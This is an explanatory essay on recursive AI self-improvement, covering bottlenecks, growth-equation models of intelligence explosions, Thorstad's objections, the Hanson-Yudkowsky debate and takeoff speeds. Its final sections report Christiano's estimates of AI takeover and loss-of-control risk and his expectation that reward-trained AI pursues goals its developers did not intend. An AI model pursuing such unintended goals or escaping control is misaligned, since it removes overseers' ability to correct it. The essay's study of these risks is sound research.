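AI researchers need chips to run on and more chips for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research computing power for the final training of its models and the rest for experiments. Suppose a company replaced 2,000 human researchers with the equivalent of 2 million AI researchers but had no more chips for experiments. Each AI researcher would have a thousandth of the computing power for experiments that each human had. The AI researchers could think longer about which experiments to run,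 but most of their ideas would go untested.

Smaller experiments are one way around this. Researchers already use small models to predict how larger ones will perform, but the results can be misleading. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when trained with a lot of computing power but fairly small gains otherwise, so a small test would have understated its benefits.

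More efficient algorithms may not solve the problem. They reduce the compute each experiment needs, but they also let the developer train a more advanced model on the same chips. If a useful experiment always has to be, say, a tenth of the size of the largest training run, experiments grow along with the model, and the developer can't run any more of them than before. Chan and colleagues say it's unclear whether experiments have to grow like this.

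Data could run short too. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress past 2028, and people may struggle to demonstrate tasks to a system that is already better at them. In mathematics and coding, developers have avoided these limits by letting models learn from their own successful attempts. AI research suits this method fairly well, because an agent can change a training program and measure the result. In biology, an agent might have to wait for a slow and expensive laboratory experiment.

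**Tasks that resist automation.** If a project takes 100 days and AI can do 90 days' worth of the work instantly, the project still takes ten days. Making the AI better at the same tasks won't shorten it further. Toner and colleagues call this the Amdahl's law model, after a rule in computer science about the slowest part of a system. In their expanding pie model, the remaining human work grows, because each advance creates a need for something new that AI can't yet do.

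Cunningham and colleagues show how AI that improves AI could produce a temporary spurt of progress. Suppose training a model has two steps that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient makes the whole process about 1.8 times as efficient, but even an infinite improvement would only double the overall efficiency. Progress would look impressive at first and then stall unless AI learned to improve the other step.

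This friction would matter much less if AI learned the remaining tasks before they held up the work. Chan and colleagues cite a mathematical model in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle overcome such bottlenecks. They add that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay difficult. Some people suspect that AI has started with the tasks that are unusually easy to describe and check. If so, its rapid progress so far is weak evidence of how it will do on the rest.

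How fast AI will progress may be hard to settle in advance. When AI models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence. People who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools, which developers would soon fix. Toner and colleagues found that both sides could explain away contrary evidence in this way.

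Some steps in the feedback loop take a fixed amount of time. A large training run can take three months or more, and a thousand times as many researchers would still have to wait for it. The loop's generation time is the time between an improvement and the successor that benefits from it. If each generation needed a new three-month training run, there could be at most four generations a year, however clever the researchers became. Experiments can cause a similar delay when researchers need the result of one to design the next.

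Developers can shorten the wait for a better model by repeatedly improving an existing one instead of training a new one from the start. More efficient training also lets them reach the same level of ability sooner, although a company may prefer to train a more capable model in the same amount of time. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much these delays would slow the loop.

### What the "self" is

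In a 2008 essay that Lambert quotes, Yudkowsky described recursion as what happens when an AI gets the problem "redesign your own cognitive algorithms". He was describing a program that rewrites itself. In the loop at AI companies, a model instead helps people and other AI systems build its successor, without having to change itself.

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in self-improvement is, and argues that where we draw the boundary around a system affects what we think it can do. Models have improved quickly at coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers and developers can train on the results. That doesn't mean they are improving at everything else they would need to build better successors. Every self-improving system needs some signal of what counts as better, and Salvaggio doubts that models can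 supply good signals for all parts of their own development.

Salvaggio compares a closed loop to a microphone that picks up sound from its own speaker again and again until it becomes a howl. AI agents are often copies of one model, so they may converge on the same ideas instead of correcting one another. As evidence, Salvaggio describes an experiment in which AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents could handle the engineering, but they made poor use of feedback and persisted with approaches that had clearly failed.

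When an agent tests a new training method, the result depends on whether the method works, not on what the agent believes. A failed experiment can therefore correct a mistake that all the copies share, so the comparison with a microphone goes too far if it suggests that the agents get back only their own output. But an experiment can only correct mistakes about the question it tests. If every copy overlooks the same promising idea, no experiment will reveal it, and the agents in Salvaggio's example were weakest at deciding when to try something else. The objection is serious for a loop without people, at least until agents get better at choosing what to investigate.

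Salvaggio's argument is weaker if the self being improved is a whole company, with its staff, models and machines. A company constantly takes in new information. Its researchers reject bad ideas, outside experts design its training environments, and customers complain when a model fails. These people make the loop less likely to recycle its own output, but they also slow it down, because an automated workforce has to wait for their work. A company that removes them to go faster takes on more of the risk that Salvaggio describes.

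If the company is treated as the self that improves, the loop also includes money. Better models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which help to produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening at AI firms, and they think it could speed up AI progress even without a large effect on the wider economy. A company short of computing power can use the revenue to buy more, which a program confined to a fixed set of machines can't do. This works best while the company's purchases are too small to raise chip prices. If every developer tries to double its computing power at once, some of the extra money will go on higher prices.

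A company also changes more slowly than a program. It has to raise money, hire people, find office space, and buy or rent hardware. Managers have to approve budgets and decide when to start a training run, and each decision is a chance to stop or redirect the loop. Toner and colleagues nevertheless expect competition to push developers to automate their work as fast as they can.

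## When the loop accelerates and whether it can run without limit

An automated research workforce pushes AI progress forward, while the growing difficulty of the remaining problems holds it back. To find out when the workforce comes out ahead, most researchers start from one equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

A measures how capable or efficient AI is, dA/dt is how fast A rises, and the constant k sets the overall pace. The growth exponent p determines how much A affects that speed. When A doubles, AI improves 2^p times as fast.

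If p is 1, AI that is twice as good improves twice as fast, so A grows exponentially, rising by the same percentage every year. If p is below 1, A keeps growing, but the percentage shrinks as A rises and each doubling takes longer than the last. If p is above 1, the percentage increases as A rises and each doubling takes less time.

Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year. After t years, A is (1 + t/2)^2 if p = 0.5, e^t if p = 1, and 1/(1 − t/2)^2 if p = 1.5.

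| Time | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 18 months | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 23 months | 3.8 | 6.8 | 576 |
| 24 months | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

The curves are hard to tell apart at six months. With p = 1.5, the first doubling takes about seven months, the second about five, and the third about three and a half. Each takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years.

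Even when the exponent p is above 1, the infinity may still be far off. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) derives a general upper bound on the date. When A and k both start at 1, the bound is 1/(p − 1) years, which is two years for p = 1.5, ten years for p = 1.1 and a century for p = 1.01.

Economists call p = 1 a knife-edge because p seems unlikely to take exactly that value. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) suggests that people might still keep progress near the knife-edge by putting up barriers whenever AI advanced alarmingly fast and removing them when it seemed slow. Governments tightened and loosened restrictions in a similar way during the COVID pandemic.

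Cunningham and colleagues treat the exponent as an elasticity, the percentage by which improvement speeds up when A rises by 1 per cent. They call growth a self-sustaining acceleration if its elasticity is above 1 and it needs no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. In a temporary spurt of progress, the elasticity starts above 1 and later falls below it.

### Where the exponent comes from

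In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation for how research produces new technology, which Ord and others apply to AI:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for crowding. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers working at once makes progress only 1.6 times as fast, because some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, each time A doubles, the annual growth rate of A that a fixed workforce can achieve falls by 29 per cent.

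As long as β is above zero, a fixed workforce can't sustain even exponential growth. Jones's explanation for the growth of the past was that technology also allowed the population to grow, which supplied more researchers. In a fully automated loop, AI supplies them. Suppose that A is the efficiency with which AI uses computing power, and that a developer has a fixed amount of computing power, C. If AI becomes twice as efficient, the developer can run twice as many copies on the same chips, so L = CA. Putting CA in place of L gives:

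dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Since δ and C are fixed, δC^λ is a constant and corresponds to k. The exponent is therefore p = 1 + λ − β. It exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, that is, when the extra researchers speed progress more than the extra difficulty slows it.

The returns to research effort, r, equal λ/β. To see why, suppose that A grows by a steady percentage each year. Workforce growth must then exactly offset the growing difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A. A therefore grows λ/β times as fast as L, and it doubles λ/β times whenever cumulative research effort doubles. Because β is positive, r is above 1 exactly when λ is above β, which is also when p is above 1.

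Researchers can estimate r from two growth rates without knowing λ or β separately, but r alone doesn't determine how strongly progress accelerates. If A and k start at 1, then with λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, r is 1.4 and p is 1.2, so A becomes infinite after five years. With λ = 0.14 and β = 0.1, r is still 1.4, but p is only 1.04, so A takes 25 years to become infinite. Ord and several economists write r for the exponent, so "r = 1.4" means different things in different papers.

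Forethought illustrates the boundary with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last (two, three, then 4.5), the doublings last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. If this second pattern continued forever, all the doublings together would take eight months. The value of r is about 0.6 in the first case and 1.7 in the second. Research gets harder in both, and the outcome depends on whether each doubling needs more or less than twice as many papers as the last. With hardware held fixed, Forethought's best guess for the real value of r was between 0.5 and 2, a range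 that includes both outcomes.

The boundary at r = 1 applies only when AI does all the research and the workforce grows in step with efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues derive a more general condition, in which r times the elasticity of research effort to AI capabilities times the elasticity of capabilities to efficiency must exceed 1. If the product of the two elasticities is a half, perhaps because people still do much of the work, r has to exceed 2.

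Ord points out that A stands for efficiency in this derivation, so the equation describes a growing number of equally clever researchers. He calls this a labour explosion and treats it as a rough lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, also account for links between research sectors and for the extra research that a richer economy can afford. Their simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, produces a singularity within six years when software research is fully automated and other sectors are only 5 per cent automated.

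### Loops that move in steps

Dates like this come from models in which AI improves continuously. In August 2026, Ord showed how much the infinity depends on that assumption.

Ord first considers the form of the growth equation. A power of A is convenient, but AI may not follow one. If dA/dt = A log A, A grows faster than exponentially but is finite at every date. AI could behave this way if A is the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as their number grows, for instance because they use one another's results. Ord later discovered that Kurzweil had preferred this form in 2003, because Kurzweil found it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. However, few functions give this kind of growth. Replacing log A with (log A)^1.1 is enough to make A reach infinity at a finite date.

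Improving in steps makes a much bigger difference. Developers have to train and test a new model before it can help with the next one, so AI improves in jumps. With p = 2 and A and k starting at 1, continuous improvement gives A = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite after one year. If AI improves only once a year, each step takes A to A + A^2, so the yearly values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million. These values grow very fast, but each is the sum of two finite numbers, so A never becomes infinite.

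If A grows in monthly steps of A^2/12, it reaches about 7 after a year and nearly 6 million after 18 months. Shorter steps bring the result closer to the continuous curve, but A stays finite as long as the steps have some minimum length.

Ord's theorem states that A becomes infinite in finite time if and only if two conditions both hold. The generation times must add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many trips round the loop fit into a limited period, and A must pass every finite level as the trips continue.

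Suppose the trips take six months, three months, six weeks and so on, halving each time. Infinitely many trips then fit into one year, so A becomes infinite by the end of that year even if each trip adds only 1. If the trips instead take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, their total time grows without limit. It grows very slowly, so more than 12,000 trips fit into the first ten years, but the number of trips before any given date is finite.

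Ord uses two imaginary loops to show how sharp the boundary is. In the first, each trip multiplies A by 2^A, and the trips take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on. In the second, the nth trip adds only 1/n to A but takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, and only this slower-growing loop reaches infinity in a finite time.

Whether a loop becomes infinite is therefore a poor measure of its danger. If A starts at 1, the loop that never becomes infinite raises A to 2, 8 and 2,048, and then to a number with 620 digits after 25 months. The loop that does become infinite takes about a century to do so, and after fifty years A is only about 70.

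Ray Solomonoff's 1985 calculation is a case in which the generation time does shrink fast enough. He imagined that AI takes over the research behind Moore's law. Each doubling of computer speed then also doubles the speed of the AI researchers, who need half as long for the next doubling. If the first takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

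The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the speed-up needn't be exponential. The total time is still finite if the nth generation of machines is n^2 times as fast as the first, but it grows without limit if the nth generation is only n times as fast.

Solomonoff's result no longer holds if there is a minimum generation time. Suppose engineers always need at least three months to bring a new chip into production. The doublings then take 24, 12, 6, 3, 3 and 3 months, and so on. Computers eventually become sixteen times faster every year, which is extraordinary by historical standards but only exponential growth.

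A quantity can double faster and faster without becoming infinite in a finite time. In the yearly series 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, the average doubling time falls from 12 months in the first year to 7.6, 4.3 and 2.2 months in the next three. The doubling time heads towards zero, but the series stays finite at every date because each trip round the loop still takes a year.

Forethought thinks that training times could keep falling towards zero if developers used part of each efficiency gain to finish training sooner. Ord expects them to reach a minimum first. Liu and colleagues add that a larger gain in one generation doesn't necessarily shorten the next, and that checking new systems may take more resources over time.

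Ord's expectation seems the safer one. Some loops already take seconds, as when an AI agent rewrites its own scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions. But if the underlying model stays the same, improvements to the scaffold will probably run out quickly. At the other extreme, replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. AI might greatly shorten each of these loops without bringing any of them to zero.

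### What would end the acceleration

Even before the loop reaches a minimum generation time, it may have more researchers than can usefully work at once. In Jones's equation, doubling the workforce speeds up progress by the same factor whether it starts with a hundred researchers or a billion. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. However many of today's engineers join a robot factory, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements in sequence.

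Better tools raise the number of researchers who can usefully work at the same time. A good simulator of the production line would let engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates AI agents does something similar for AI research. If these tools improve at least as quickly as the workforce grows, the standard results hold. If they lag behind the workforce but still improve faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

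Trammell says hardly anyone has studied which of these is true. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed period, to see when additional agents mostly duplicate work. AI agents may at first be much easier to coordinate than human researchers, since new copies need no training and can share their code and results. That would greatly increase how many can work together, but it wouldn't remove the limit.

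A could also reach a ceiling. Ord lists several. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself, since even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world and could still lose a sufficiently unequal game. Resources are the next limit, because the solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars and expanding beyond it would be slow. Silicon chips and neural networks may each have limits far below what some other technology could achieve. Training data may lack information that people never write down. The AI that starts the process may also have flaws that stop it well before any of these ceilings.

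Jafari and colleagues derive limits on the speed of improvement from some physical constraints. Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, and every data centre has a limited supply of power, cooling and bandwidth. If a developer can't expand these supplies, the physical limits may be enough to rule out runaway improvement. More efficient software does more with the same equipment, but only up to a point.

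The early part of a growth curve may not show that growth has a ceiling. A standard equation for growth that levels off is dA/dt = kA − kA^2/K, where K is the ceiling. If K is a million, the ceiling slows growth by only 0.1 per cent when A is 1,000, but by half when A is 500,000. Ord suggests that growth faster than exponential could level off in much the same way.

Forethought expects r to fall as software improves, because r has to be zero at the physical limit, where more research can't improve the software. Once r dropped below 1, progress would start to slow. Forethought sees no good reason to expect the limit to lie just above human level, because humans are probably just the first species on Earth clever enough to do science, not the cleverest possible. This leaves room for large gains, but it doesn't show how quickly r would fall.

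Ord combines a minimum generation time with a ceiling on A to describe an explosion in four phases, which he numbers from zero.

| Phase | What happens | Shape of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People do the research | Exponential, at a human pace |
| 1 | AI takes over more of the work, and the generation time falls towards machine speed | Faster than exponential |
| 2 | AI does all the research, but the generation time has stopped falling | Exponential, at a much higher rate |
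| 3 | A approaches a ceiling | Slows down and levels off |

In this scenario, progress accelerates only while AI is replacing people and shortening the loop. The scenario assumes that each pass through the loop improves A by the same percentage. If each pass added a fixed amount, growth in phase 2 would be linear. If the percentage rose with A, as in the series 1, 2, 6, 42, growth would remain faster than exponential until A neared the ceiling.

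### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He objects to the assumption that its intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude greater than that of people. In one model by Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad argues that such a strong claim needs equally strong evidence.

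Thorstad compares it with forecasts of world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known model from 1960 predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026 if growth continued in the same way. The population in 2026 was a little over 8 billion, and the United Nations projection he cites shows it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad gives several reasons to expect AI growth to slow down too, including diminishing returns, bottlenecks and physical limits. He also finds the main opposing arguments too weak to outweigh them. Chalmers, for example, thinks that a 10 per cent gain in intelligence would probably let AI design successors that improve by more than 10 per cent. In support, he notes that Alan Turing's greater intelligence made the difference between inventing the computer and, like an average person, inventing nothing important.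 Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show what would happen after many rounds of self-improvement.

Bostrom calculates how fast AI improves by dividing the effort put into improving it by the difficulty of doing so. If a constant effort has doubled AI's capability, A, every 18 months, the rate of improvement is proportional to A. Once AI supplies the effort, the effort also grows in proportion to A, so the rate becomes proportional to A squared, which makes the exponent p equal to 2. But Harris (2024), summarizing Thorstad's paper, explains that the effort behind this progress was growing. The research needed to keep Moore's law going rose about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

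This is a good objection to p = 2, but it doesn't bring p below 1. With a doubling every two years, hardware capacity doubled about 21 times over that period, while research increased eighteenfold, or about four doublings. That puts r at roughly 5. Forethought's estimates for computer hardware are similar, at about 7 in general and 5 for AI chips, though it warns that they may be too high. Even with steeply diminishing returns, chip research would therefore have accelerated if better chips had supplied all the researchers, money and factories it needed.

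In the discussion below Harris's summary, Jaime Sevilla added that standard economic models can produce growth towards infinity even when ideas get harder to find, provided that AI can do most economically useful work and the economy can keep producing more AI workers. Thorstad replied that he had offered diminishing returns as one of five reasons for doubt, not as a decisive obstacle, and that he was asking for an argument strong enough to overcome those reasons.

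An estimate of r above 1 would be part of such an argument, but it has the same weakness as Chalmers's example, because it describes only the range over which people have measured r. Ord's mathematics supports Thorstad here. Whether A becomes infinite depends on the entire future of the process, so returns over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an infinity. If AI improved by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, 30 per cent in the month after, and so on, A would be finite at every date, even though the first few months would look like the start of a singularity. The same uncertainty makes it hard to be confident that growth will slow soon.

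Thorstad's evidence about computer performance is weaker than it looks. He cites research in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reserves. The chess and Go gains were measured in Elo ratings, but as Ord points out, the Elo scale is logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds. This doesn't refute the other three examples, but it shows that the shape of a curve can depend on the choice of scale.

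History gives some support to both sides. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer's finding that over the past million years the human population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size, which corresponds to p = 2 in the growth equation. Sevilla and another commenter, Ryan Greenblatt, took the long record as evidence that economic growth had accelerated for most of history. Thorstad saw only occasional shifts from slower to faster exponential growth. Kremer's finding suggests that acceleration can last for a very long time, but the failure of the population forecast for 2026 shows that it can also stop within a few decades.

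Part of the disagreement is about how long growth would have to accelerate. A reader of another summary of the paper, also titled *Summary*, asked why more than a few days of it would be necessary. The reply was that a short burst would resemble population growth since 1800, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. That is true if A only quadruples, but with p = 1.5 in the earlier example, A passes 1,000 after about 23 months. The result depends on how many times A multiplies before growth slows down, and A can double many times in a short period. Ord argues that the growth equation could be useful even if it fitted only briefly, so long as A rose by many orders of magnitude in that time.

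*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) also puts the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion. They would have to explain how AI could keep producing new conceptual frameworks at an ever faster pace without human direction. The article compares existing self-improving programs to laboratory work on the origin of life, which has produced many of the components but not a living system. A single breakthrough by AI wouldn't meet the burden of proof, because the predicted explosion is a process that sustains itself.

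Nobody has shown that the acceleration would continue across many orders of magnitude, but an explosion doesn't have to go that far to matter. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* considers the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI's capabilities in ways that matter for safety.

### What "unbounded" can mean

A quantity that grows without bound, in the mathematical sense, eventually passes any given level, but it may take centuries to do so. In the first example, A has no upper limit even when p is 0.5, yet it takes about 61 years to reach 1,000.

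A measure can also become infinite when nothing else does. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. A system that makes one mistake every 100 hours might improve to one every 1,000 hours, and then to none at all. Its average time between mistakes would then be infinite, but only because it had become fully reliable at those tasks. It might still be slow, expensive or unable to do anything else.

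Ord applies this to the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take people. If it became infinite, AI would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in the test, but it could still be worse than a person at learning on the job or coming up with original ideas.

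Whether growth counts as faster than exponential can also depend on the measure. If A grows exponentially, its logarithm grows only linearly. Whether growth reaches infinity depends less on the measure, because whenever A becomes infinite, its logarithm does too. But a score that can't exceed 100 per cent stays finite even if A becomes infinite.

Outside mathematics, people who call AI progress "unbounded" often just mean that it would be too fast for anyone to keep up with. This doesn't require an infinity or even an r above 1. Forethought considers a fully automated loop in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the one before, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. AI software still improves about thirtyfold in less than a year.

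In Ord's last example, the shape of the curve doesn't change. If AI made research ten times as fast, k would be ten times as large and p would stay the same. Thorstad calls this accelerated rather than accelerating growth, and his objection doesn't rule it out. AI would make as much progress each year as humans alone would make in a decade, which Ord thinks could already be dangerously fast.

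## Why fast improvement and high intelligence can occur separately

If AI made research ten times as fast but left the growth exponent unchanged, progress would be rapid but not a runaway. A runaway can also begin while progress still looks ordinary. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, by Mikhail Burtsev, uses a mathematical model to distinguish rapid progress from a runaway. In the model, the feedback loop becomes self-amplifying when a reproduction number passes 1, however capable AI is at that point.

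In epidemiology, the reproduction number is the average number of people whom each infected person infects, and an outbreak grows if it is above 1. Burtsev's version measures how much further improvement one small improvement causes in the next development cycle:

R = χa/σ

- a is the gain from better AI: how much a small advance in AI would raise the productivity of later AI research if researchers could use everything the AI produced.
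- χ is the share of that gain, between 0 and 1, that survives the development process. Some of the AI's ideas fail their tests, wait for computing power or never reach the successor.
- σ is the rate at which research gets harder as AI advances.

Suppose a slightly better AI could make research 3 per cent more productive, but only half of this gain survives, leaving 1.5 per cent. The same advance uses up an easy discovery, which makes the remaining research 1 per cent harder. R, the ratio of the surviving gain to the added difficulty, is then 1.5, so the next cycle produces a larger improvement. If only a quarter of the gain survived, R would be 0.75, and the improvements would shrink with each cycle and die away.

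χ can be high even when people remain in the process, as long as they check and use the AI's work efficiently. A fully autonomous system has a low χ if most of its results fail evaluation.

The length of a cycle limits how quickly the effect of a gain can grow. When R is 1.5, the effect of a small gain grows at most 1.5-fold per cycle, so it takes at least ln 2 ÷ ln 1.5, or about 1.7 cycles, to double. That is about 10 months if a cycle lasts six months, and about 2 months if it lasts a tenth of a year. This doubling time applies to the effect of the original gain, not to the overall ability of AI.

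The actual doubling can be far slower. Suppose research advances at a pace that makes it about 10 per cent harder each year. With R at 1.5 and six-month cycles, the doubling then takes about 15 years. If the developer spent enough to make research advance ten times as fast, the doubling would take 2.4 years. R would still be 1.5, because faster research brings gains sooner but also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. No amount of spending could bring the doubling time below 10 months unless the cycle were also shortened.

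### Slow runaways and fast ordinary progress

Burtsev illustrates the difference with scenarios that differ only in the gain, a. They assume that existing approaches to AI have a limit, with AGI halfway to it and superintelligence four-fifths of the way. Without a loop, AGI arrives after 24 years, a figure chosen to fit expert surveys. The last two columns come from Burtsev's simulations, and the starting values of R follow from the model's equations.

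| Gain (a) | R at the start | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no loop) | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 3.75 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

When a is 0.5, R never reaches 1, but superintelligence still arrives 22 years sooner than it would without a loop. If human researchers worked at ten times the baseline pace, AGI would arrive in 2.4 years even without a loop, sooner than in any row of the table.

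When a is 6, the loop is self-amplifying from the first day, but after a year capability has risen less than 2 per cent further than it would have without a loop, a difference too small to detect from test scores alone. When a is 3, R rises slightly above 1 and the loop is self-amplifying for a while, but this period ends well before AGI. It still leaves AI permanently ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

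The dates are not forecasts, because nobody has measured the gain, or how quickly research gets harder, in the way the model requires. R also depends on how capable the AI is. In these scenarios, χ rises with capability, from 0.5 at the start towards 1, while research gets harder as AI nears the limit of existing methods. R can therefore pass 1 at different levels of capability in different research systems, and a scientific breakthrough could push it back above 1 after it has fallen.

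### One project or a whole economy

In late 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on a blog whether one AI project could improve itself so quickly that it overtook everyone else. The posts later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which develops a set of tools that help improve one another. It keeps the main improvements to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of success.

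The nearest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But it didn't become radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it broke up after Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough. Most tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

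Yudkowsky replied that competitors differ in "recursivity", the speed at which what they produce becomes an input to their next round of work. He thought this helped explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not. Engelbart's tools could help his engineers but couldn't give them better brains, whereas an AI that redesigned AI would improve the part that does the thinking. Hanson didn't see why this would give AI a larger cumulative advantage than human teams had.

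In a later post, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson expected the world economy to go through a transition lasting roughly a decade at some point in the next few centuries. After that, it might double every few months, compared with every fifteen years now. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he also thought the first AIs would be uploaded human brains. In that case, the economy could grow very fast even though its new workers started with ordinary human abilities.

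Burtsev's model supports Hanson on one point, because a self-amplifying loop can be spread across several organisations. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each passes improvements worth 0.4 to the other. The reproduction number for the pair is 1.1, so together they have a self-amplifying loop that neither has alone. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, three groups that freely share their advances get from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, while three secretive laboratories take 6.1 years despite putting more effort into research.

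Hanson also expected information leaks to keep the leader from getting too far ahead. Some evidence for this had appeared by November 2026. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September, said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought they had enough access to take most of the companies' algorithmic work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

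But a rival that copies everything after six months is still six months behind, and this matters more the faster the loop runs. If capability doubles every two years, the leader is only 19 per cent more capable. If it doubles every two months, the leader is eight times as capable. A fast enough loop could therefore give one project the kind of advantage Yudkowsky feared, even if it couldn't keep its secrets for long.

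### Gradual but rapid takeoff

Christiano took up Hanson's side of the argument in the following decade. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) contrasts a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration across the economy. Christiano expected the second, which he called slow takeoff and defined as the economy doubling over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even slow takeoff would be far faster than any past growth of the world economy.

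His main argument was that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the best version. Somebody will therefore build the worse version first, and if it is almost as useful, it will already have transformed the world by the time the best one arrives. He applied the same reasoning to self-improvement. A weaker AI would also improve itself, only more slowly, so the loop would strengthen gradually instead of starting suddenly at some level of intelligence.

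Christiano considered human evolution the best argument for a fast takeoff. Human brains are not very different from chimpanzee brains, but human technology is far more powerful. If AI made a similar jump, a slightly worse version of a powerful system might be nearly useless. He replied that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas developers would make each AI system as useful as they could. According to Astral Codex Ten, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

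Gradual change can still leave people little time. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to skiing down Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly lower than the last. In Tom Davidson's economic model, which the post discusses, about three years pass between AI that can do 20 per cent of jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, and significantly superhuman AI follows within another year.

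In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (September 2026), Christiano warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He thought AI could take over all AI research within anywhere from several months to several years. The feedback loop might then be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. If so, six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the roughly nine years since the transformer was invented. He believed the result would be superintelligence.

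He put the overall risk of losing control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years, and described these numbers as subjective. By November he thought the risk of an AI takeover within a year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. Constantin reports that he put the chance of superintelligence arriving within a year at roughly one in three if developers didn't slow down. He changed his view partly because AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

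The scenario Christiano warned of in 2026, superintelligence within a year, is much closer to what he had called fast takeoff, because it would leave no time for the economy to double over four years first. Weaker systems did come first, as he had argued, but his assumption that they would transform the economy before stronger ones arrived is doubtful. AI can become very good at AI research while most other industries have barely changed, because software companies can use a new model immediately, while hospitals and factories can't.

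In this warning, level and speed depend on each other. AI must first be able to do all of the research, and the feedback loop then takes it to superintelligence. The loss of control requires more than speed. Christiano also expects AI trained to maximize reward to pursue goals that its developers didn't intend.

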